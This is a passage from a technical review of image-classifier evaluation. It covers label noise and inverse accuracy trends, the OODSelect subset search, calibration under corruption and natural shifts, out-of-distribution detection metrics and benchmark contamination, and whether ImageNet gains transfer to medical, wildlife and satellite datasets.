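They first tested the idea on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, with networks trained until they made no mistakes on the training data. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when few labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were. They then trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which region predicts the label, with a label noise probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised all the noisy labels, higher ID accuracy was associated with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive for models trained on clean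 labels, and positive but weaker for models trained on noisy labels that they had not fully memorised.

For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove how the damage can build up. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift moves these features against the weights by $\gamma$ on average, with spread $\sigma$. The score of a typical image then falls by at least $k\tau\gamma$. If no image in the positive class had a score above $C$ before the shift, and $k\tau\gamma$ is larger than $C$, the chance that the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

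$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For the invented values $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is zero with 20 nuisance features, 71% with 40 and over 99% with 80. Each feature does little harm, but the effects add up because they all act in the same direction. This also explains why, in the researchers' simulations, more training data with the same share of wrong labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them.

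The theorem applies only when the shift pushes against the classifier's nuisance weights, which may not happen in practice. A noise probability of 0.5 is also extreme. ReImageNet's annotators found about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels to be wrong, and accuracy on the line holds very well for ImageNetV2. Still, in a field with unreliable labels, a line found on cleaner data may not hold, and stopping training early is a simple precaution.

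Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the trend in their datasets. This is consistent with the two-feature example, because the colour correlation in their Colored MNIST test weakened but did not reverse, and using a shortcut can still improve accuracy on the shifted data if the correlation remains strong enough.

### OODSelect

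A test set can also contain an inverse correlation that the average hides. Teney and colleagues mention an earlier example, a subset called CIFAR-10-Neg on which better classifiers do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method, OODSelect, that searches for such subsets:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and split them into separate groups for selection, validation and testing.
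2. Record each model's ID accuracy, and whether it classifies each OOD image correctly.
3. Fix the size $S$ of the subset and give every OOD image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights until the correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy across the selection models is as low as possible:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

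5. Keep the selected images and measure the correlation again on the test models.

The second term of the objective keeps the total weight close to $S$. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Images or texts | Largest inverse subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
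| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new source | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita, a new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected images. On Terra Incognita, it fell from 0.89 for the full test set to −0.77 for a selection of up to 1,000 images. These full-set correlations are weaker than those in *Accuracy on the Line*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.09.

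### Whether selecting images afterwards is fair evidence

A search through 70,000 images for a negative correlation might find one that holds only for the models used in the search, so the researchers also measured the correlation on other models. On the X-rays, it stayed negative even when the selection and test models came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. The search doesn't always find many such images, and the subset it found in PACS was small.

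Wrong labels are a more serious concern. In a two-class task, a better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabelled image, which the test counts as a mistake. A collection of mislabelled images would therefore show this inverse correlation. The paper's results for vision-language models are evidence against that explanation. These models had no training on the ID set, and their accuracy on the selected images rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, they should have shown an inverse correlation too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally new, or equally familiar, to them.

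The size of a subset doesn't show how many of its images better models do worse on. A subset's accuracy is an average over its images, so a minority of them can determine the sign of its correlation with ID accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 images, 25 have a covariance of 4 with ID accuracy (in arbitrary units), 55 have a covariance of zero and 20 have a covariance of −1. The average over all 100 is +0.8, but without the first 25 it is about −0.27. The search would therefore find an inverse subset with 75% of the images, though better models do worse on only 20%. Similarly, the result for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models misdiagnose 77% of patients more often.

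It is also unclear what the selected images have in common. On Terra Incognita, the excluded images tend to show centred bobcats in daylight, while the selected ones show partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. This is consistent with models using a shortcut that works in daylight. On the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. Automatic descriptions of the subsets were unreliable. An inverse correlation shows that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on some images. A spurious correlation is a plausible cause, but the method doesn't identify the feature responsible.

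OODSelect is good evidence that an overall positive correlation can hide groups of images on which better models do worse, but weaker evidence about how many images are affected or why. In a preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation. In the published abstract they write that it "can be" one, which the evidence supports better.

The researchers recommend using the large subsets as test sets in their own right. As with ImageNet-A, the selection puts conventional baselines at a disadvantage, so a gain on these subsets is convincing only if the method also does better on a group of images chosen for a stated reason, such as all the night-time pictures.

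### A check before testing a method against spurious correlations

A benchmark suits this purpose if relying on the spurious feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Researchers can check that with baseline models before they train the new method:

1. **Name the feature and measure it.** Use metadata, or label a few hundred images by hand, to estimate how well the feature alone predicts the class in the training and test data. If it predicts almost as well in the test data, choose another test set.
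2. **Train models that differ in how much they use the feature.** Include some trained on data where the feature and the class are independent, for example after rebalancing the groups or replacing the backgrounds. Ten architectures with the same training data may all have learned the same shortcut.
3. **Save every epoch and plot ID against OOD accuracy.** Use a probit or logit scale, and give each architecture and pre-trained network its own plot as well as a combined one.
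4. **Compare the models that use the feature with those that don't.** The benchmark is suitable if the models that use it do better on ID data and worse on OOD data. If they do better on both, it rewards the shortcut.
5. **Repeat the comparison within groups fixed in advance**, such as ships on land and ships on water, in case the average hides a reversal.

The shape of a plot of OOD accuracy against ordinary accuracy can help explain an unclear result. Teney and colleagues associate a rising line with a mild shift, and a vertical band or formless cloud with training data that several different solutions fit. In the last two cases, comparing methods requires training with more random seeds. A flat line at low OOD accuracy suggests a shift so severe that nothing the models learned carries over, so a method's failure there is weak evidence about how it handles shortcuts.

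Even if the benchmark passes, choosing the final model by ID accuracy favours models that rely on the shortcut, and choosing it by accuracy on the test images leaks test information into model selection. A separate validation set in which the spurious correlation is also weak or reversed avoids both problems, as long as the baseline and the new method use it in the same way.

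## Measuring calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images

A classifier that loses accuracy in fog does less harm if its confidence falls too, because people can then check its low-confidence answers. If an image shows none of the classes the classifier knows, every answer is wrong, so it should flag the image instead. Researchers use ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to test both abilities, which they call calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

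### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to its top class. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort $N$ test images by confidence into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

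$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 200 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 85% | 300 | 75 | 65 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Above 85% | 500 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 2.5 |

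The ECE is 6.5 points. If fog lowers the three accuracies to 30%, 50% and 70% while the model stays as confident as before, the gaps grow to 20, 25 and 25 points and the ECE rises to 24. The ECE rises by 17.5 points, the same amount that overall accuracy falls, because confidence doesn't fall.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of every class, so a model that gives each class a probability of 10% for every image has an ECE of zero but is right only a tenth of the time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the images. The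 model that always predicts 10% scores 0.9, and a perfect model scores 0. But the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by being right more often.

### Calibration under growing corruption

The standard way to fix an overconfident model is temperature scaling. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores $z$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant $T$ first:

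$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

If there are two classes and their raw scores differ by 3, the model's confidence is 95%. Dividing the scores by $T=2$ lowers it to 82%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose $T$ on held-out images from the same source as the training data, so it may not suit images from other sources.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this with 16 types of corruption at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tried temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network at test time and averages many predictions. The table gives the quartiles of each method's ECE across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

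| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

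Calibration got worse with stronger corruption for every method, but much less so for ensembles. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but an error 7 points higher at the upper quartile. A test on ordinary or mildly corrupted images could therefore favour the wrong method. Ensembles may hold up better because networks that agree on ordinary images often disagree on corrupted ones, which makes their average less confident, whereas temperature scaling divides the logits by the same $T$ for every image. Extra capacity doesn't explain the result, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

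The same experiments suggest that these results may not carry over to other datasets. The best method on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, learns a probability distribution over the network's weights, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. Ensembles had a much lower ECE than the standard model on images, but not on a dataset of advertising clicks, where the median ECE was 10.0 points for ensembles and 9.7 for the standard model. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on that dataset, raising the median ECE to 11.3.

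### Calibration under natural shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that most later methods for calibration under shift were again tested only on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, whose images include mammograms from new scanners, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides and wildlife camera photos.

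Energy-based calibration, one of the methods they tested, had the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It chooses a separate temperature for each image. Its developers fitted it partly on photographs of textures unrelated to the task, while the older methods used only ordinary images. Roschewitz and colleagues added the same textures to the data for the older methods and also ran energy-based calibration without them. For single models, adding the textures was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever calibration method they used. The newer methods did not necessarily improve much on simple ones. Part of energy-based calibration's lead on the standard benchmarks may therefore have come from its extra data.

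The improvement under shift often made calibration on ordinary images worse. That makes sense for temperature scaling. No class is right for a photograph of bark, so fitting $T$ on such photographs should lower the model's confidence on ordinary images too.

Ensembling improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data, which supports the 2019 result on a much wider range of images. With the texture images excluded, it worked best when each network was calibrated before averaging. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them gave the best results overall. Special training losses helped only in models that were not calibrated afterwards. These results don't guarantee good calibration at a particular new site, and a later section covers evidence that calibration carries over poorly to new data.

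### AUROC and the false-positive rate

In research on OOD detection, "OOD" usually refers to an image of a class the model wasn't trained to recognize. A blurry photo of a dog counts as in-distribution if the model was trained to recognize dogs. To avoid confusion with shifted images, the rest of this section uses "known" for images of classes the model was trained to recognize and "unknown" for all others.

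A detector gives every image a score and flags the image as unknown if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). Two measures are common:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50%.
- **FPR@95** is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. The threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images, and FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that it also accepts. Lower is better.

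Take 20 known and 10 unknown images with these invented scores:

| Score | Known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5 |

A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 known images (95%) and two of the ten unknown ones, so FPR@95 is 20%. AUROC is the share of the 200 pairs of a known and an unknown image in which the known image scores higher. The 15 known images at 0.95 each score higher than all ten unknown images, the four at 0.60 each score higher than eight, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than five. That makes 150 + 32 + 5 = 187 pairs, so AUROC is 93.5%.

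FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known images. If the four at 0.60 scored 0.45 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.45 and FPR@95 would rise to 50%, while AUROC would fall only to 87.5%.

Some papers define FPR@95 the other way round, as the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the original example, the detector must catch all ten unknown images to reach 95%, and it then also flags five, or 25%, of the known images. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

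### ImageNet as known data, another dataset as unknown

The usual test uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet's validation images as the known images and images from other datasets as the unknown ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised this protocol and used it to evaluate about 40 methods. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test images, so OpenOOD provides separate validation images for tuning.

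OpenOOD divides the unknown datasets into near ones, which are hard to tell from the known data, and far ones. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, drawn from other classes in the full ImageNet database, and NINCO. The far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues chose this grouping based on how well detectors did, so detectors score lower on the near sets partly by definition.

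The table gives AUROC (%) for four detectors. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images. ReAct caps unusually large values in the network's features, and ASH removes some values and rescales the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
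| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scores more than 12 points below plain confidence. The different networks (a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet) may partly explain this, but a result on one standard benchmark still doesn't carry over to the other.

Some robustness methods also seem to help detection. AugMix raised near AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2% when combined with ASH. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with a smaller network, the same combination gained only 0.5 points. AugMix also raised standard accuracy in both cases. More accurate models tend to detect unknown images better when the score is MSP, so standard accuracy probably confounds these measurements as it does robustness measurements.

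The standard protocol doesn't penalise a detector for flagging unusual images of known classes, because it includes only ordinary images of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added shifted images of known classes, from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, and required detectors to accept them. All the current methods performed poorly on this version. A wildlife camera needs a detector that can pass it, since otherwise fog would cause many false alarms.

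### Known classes among the unknown images

Many supposedly unknown test images show ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for *In or Out?* (2023). They found known classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the known object is incidental, such as the zebra in a picture of a striped texture.

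This contamination makes detectors look worse than they are. A detector that rejected every truly unknown image and accepted 95% of the known ones would still have a reported FPR@95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, since 95% of 41.6% is 39.5%. In a later test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a real detector scored 33.1%, apparently better than this ideal one. If the 41.6% estimate is right, the real detector must have wrongly rejected at least a fifth of the images that show known classes, and those mistakes improved its score.

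Better models lose the most when test images labelled as unknown contain ImageNet objects. In one picture of a flying fox, a bat that ImageNet lacks, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background. This counted as an error because the picture was labelled as unknown. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with rejecting the picture. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from each class average. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

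Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Some classes are difficult because they resemble ImageNet classes. The best detector accepted as known 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which are very similar to ImageNet's "sea lion" class, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the model classified as bagels.

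They also tried simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera could produce. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed badly on these. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as known, while a detector based on plain confidence rejected them all. A detector can fail this way despite a good average on photographs, so such images are worth testing separately.

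### Detectors that recognise the dataset

A second flaw in the protocol makes detectors look better than they are. Some detectors learn from examples of unknown images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same dataset. A detector can pass this test by learning what that dataset looks like, which won't help it detect unknown images from other sources.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect by comparing two tests. In the usual test, they fitted a detector on half of an unknown dataset and scored it on the other half. In the stricter test, they fitted it on all but one of the unknown datasets and scored it on the one left out. The table gives average AUROC (%) over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks. For the second row, the usual test instead meant choosing one constant on OpenOOD's validation images.

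| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 13 weights on summary measurements | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A weight for every network feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, the largest linear detector seemed to gain 9.8 points over no fitting, but only about a quarter of that gain remained on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1 points.

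The cause seems to be information about which known classes an image resembles. If the unknown images are all plants, for example, a detector can learn that anything close to "daisy" is unknown. This rule works on other plants but fails on furniture. Lee and Kang checked this by fitting detectors to the list of an image's distances from all the classes, either unsorted or sorted by size. Sorting keeps every distance but hides which class each one belongs to. With 13 fitted weights on ImageNet, the difference between the two tests was 11.5 points for the unsorted list and 2.3 for the sorted one.

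For linear detectors, they also derived a formula for the loss on a new dataset. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of unknown dataset $t$ and those of the known images, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other unknown datasets. If $d'$ is the separation between known and unknown scores in standard deviations, then

$$d'_{\text{usual}} - d'_{\text{new}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

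If all unknown datasets differ from the known images in the same direction, the angle is zero and the detector loses no separation. If the difference has length 2 and the angle is 60°, the detector loses one standard deviation of separation. Across 274 combinations of network and fitted features, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

This criticism applies to detectors that fit many weights to unknown images. MSP fits no parameters, and choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images did not inflate results, so the result doesn't discredit most of the simple detectors in the OpenOOD comparison. Anyone who fits more than one constant should hold out whole datasets, as WILDS holds out whole hospitals.

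### Unknown images from ImageNet itself

Even a detector that isn't fitted to any data may benefit when unfamiliar images come from another collection, because they can differ in cameras, framing or processing as well as in class, and any of these differences might lower a model's confidence. Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids differences between sources because it consists of the 655 ImageNet validation images that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed to show none of the 1,000 classes. For each image, annotators had to agree on a specific name outside ImageNet's list. One image, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a small fish called a Denison barb.

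The table gives results for EVA-02, the most accurate of the supervised models tested. For each test set and measure, it shows whichever of 21 detectors scored best on that same test, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

| Unknown images | Number | FPR@95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8 | 96.2 |
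| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0 | 84.2 |

FPR@95 is almost four times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error is at most 3.9 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

Missing source cues are only one possible explanation, because these images are also harder than typical unknown images. ImageNet's original annotators had mistaken each one for a member of the 1,000 classes, and 358 of the 655 show a close relative of the labeled class, such as a different breed of dog. Separating the two effects would require images from a different source that resemble the 1,000 classes just as closely.

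A test with vision-language models such as CLIP suggests that most of the images are clear enough to tell apart from the known classes. Users supply the class names for these models, so they can add names of things outside the known classes and flag any image that matches those names better. When a language model suggested 20 similar but different things per class, the average FPR@95 of eight vision-language models fell from 77.8% to 58.6%. With the true names of the unknown objects, it fell to 13.8%, but in practice nobody has a list of every unknown object that might turn up.

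### Whether detector rankings hold elsewhere

The best detector depends on how the classifier was trained. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector combined with a vision transformer pre-trained on the full ImageNet database beat every other combination Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, but with other models it often did worse than other detectors. Models pre-trained with CLIP and then fine-tuned were among the most accurate classifiers but were surprisingly poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

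*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two similar datasets. With a convolutional network, scores based on the logits did best on unfamiliar images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions. The choice of detector also depends on how the network was trained. The paper cites a study of 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s with different training recipes, in which no detector was best for every recipe.

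Researchers tried to predict which detectors would work well for a new model from measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. After learning from one type of convolutional network, the method suggested about eight detectors for each network of another type. The best of these came much closer to the best possible choice than any single fixed detector. Some of that advantage comes from having about eight attempts, because random lists of the same length also beat the best fixed detector, though by less. On 47 ImageNet models, the suggestions were about as good as random lists.

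The evidence from medical images is thin. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no method beat plain confidence across all the sources of failure it covered, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which feature-based detectors did best. These results may be compatible, because studies of failure often include a model's ordinary mistakes on known classes, and simple probability scores also did best at catching those on the CIFAR datasets. A hospital that wants to catch both misread X-rays and images of the wrong body part may need a different detector for each, and an ImageNet ranking is little help in choosing either.

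## Whether better ImageNet models do better in medicine, ecology and remote sensing

Hospitals and wildlife surveys that fine-tune a pre-trained network on their own images usually hope that a better ImageNet score will mean better results on the new task. They may care about accuracy on new images from the same source as the fine-tuning images, or after a further shift, such as a move to a second hospital. A pre-trained network can improve one kind of accuracy without improving the other, and the best-known studies measured only the first.

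### Twelve datasets from the web

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets and flowers. When they froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the new tasks. The correlation was 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network, and 0.55 when they trained the same architectures from scratch.

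These figures use each network's average accuracy over all 12 datasets, on a logit scale. Averaging cancels much of the variation between datasets, so a correlation of 0.96 doesn't mean that the better ImageNet network will be more accurate on any particular dataset.

The result for frozen features also depended on how the networks were trained on ImageNet. With publicly available networks, Kornblith and colleagues found only a low, statistically insignificant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks. Some of those networks had been trained with dropout or with label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities. Such settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they changed accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks. The correlation of 0.99 appeared only after the researchers retrained every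 network with the same settings. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to these settings.

### Six datasets from practical applications

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that the images in those 12 datasets all came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, so the tasks were less varied than they looked. For their own study, they chose six datasets of images collected for the purpose of classifying them. Four came from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions.

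They fine-tuned 19 architectures, ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and including three vision transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and training schedule for each one. Over the full range, better ImageNet models generally did better on the new tasks, but much of that trend came from the weakest models. The table gives the correlation and slope for models above 70% on ImageNet.

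| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Measure | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas, microscope images | 22,582 | 28 | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps, wild animals | 14,071 | 15 | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC, melanoma | 46,372 | 2 | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 5 | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019, diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
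| EuroSAT, land use from satellites | 21,600 | 10 | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

All the measures have a maximum of 100. Ten more points on ImageNet came with 2.9 more points on protein images, 1.1 more on camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

The correlations also give a rough idea of how precise these slopes are. For a slope $b$ with correlation $r$ across $n$ models, the standard error is

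$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = |b|\sqrt{\frac{1/r^2 - 1}{n-2}}$$

Even if all 19 models counted, the 95% margin would be about ±0.55 for protein images and ±0.33 for camera traps, but less than ±0.1 for melanoma, cassava and eye disease. The evidence that gains were small on those last three datasets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were larger on the protein images and camera traps.

The camera-trap result also applies only to locations seen in training. The dataset has separate test sets for those locations and for new ones, and Fang and colleagues used only the first.

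### Ruling out a performance ceiling

If accuracy on a task doesn't rise with ImageNet accuracy, it could mean that ImageNet progress doesn't help, or that the task leaves no room for improvement. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, for example, a mediocre ImageNet model already reaches 99%, so a better one has almost nothing to gain. Competition leaderboards help distinguish these explanations. Hundreds of teams compete for the top score, and if the winners score well above the level where ImageNet models plateau, the task still has room for improvement.

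The APTOS competition asked for a grade from 0 to 4 for the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Its score, quadratic weighted kappa, compares a model's grades with clinicians' grades:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of images with true grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the expected number if true and predicted grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. A mistake of three grades counts nine times as much as a mistake of one.

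The winning entry scored 0.936. It combined several networks and used more augmentation, larger images and 88,702 extra photographs from an earlier competition. One of its networks, an Inception-ResNet v2 from 2017, scored 0.927 on its own. When Fang and colleagues added augmentation, extra data and larger images to their own models, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. These scores were at least 0.03 higher than those of their original models.

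More varied colours and geometric distortions alone could account for an improvement of 0.03, or three points on the table's scale. The fitted slope predicts a gain of only a tenth of a point from ten more points on ImageNet. For this dataset, changing the training data and augmentation was clearly a better use of time than switching to a newer architecture.

The leaderboard shows that better scores were possible, but not that a better architecture could have achieved them with the original data, because many of the winners' gains came from extra data and ensembles. On cassava leaves, the winning team's EfficientNet, MobileNet and vision transformer scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%, and combining them gave 91.3%, so there was room for at least a small improvement. EuroSAT had no such competition, but every model above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5% there, so its flat slope is probably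 a ceiling effect.

The result also depends on the measure. On melanoma, plain accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely than AUROC did. But AUROC is the more useful measure here, because only 8.8% of the images show melanoma, so a model that labels every image benign would be 91.2% accurate.

### Possible reasons for the difference

Fang and colleagues considered several possible reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Their datasets have few classes, but so does CIFAR-10, where they reproduced the strong correlation with their own training setup. The training sets were of similar size in both studies, and a model's parameter count didn't predict its results well either.

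Their preferred explanation is the source of the images. Their six datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets are, as measured by Fréchet inception distance. Results on ImageNot, whose images also come from the web, fit this explanation. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that six learning algorithms that had improved ImageNet scores brought similar gains on ImageNot.

Distance from ImageNet doesn't explain which of the six datasets benefited. The cassava leaf images are ordinary colour photographs, yet their slope was almost zero, while the largest slope was for microscope images of proteins. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger models help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement, which would fit the protein images.

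Pre-training on other data sometimes helped. After fine-tuning, a large, high-resolution CLIP model did better than all 19 ImageNet models, though it also differed from them in size and resolution. Among networks with the same architecture, CLIP's pre-training helped on the protein images, camera traps and cassava leaves, but the results on the other three datasets were less clear.

Augmentation during pre-training also had mixed effects. AugMix and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, both raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Of the two, only RandAugment improved the fine-tuned model on camera-trap images and eye photographs.

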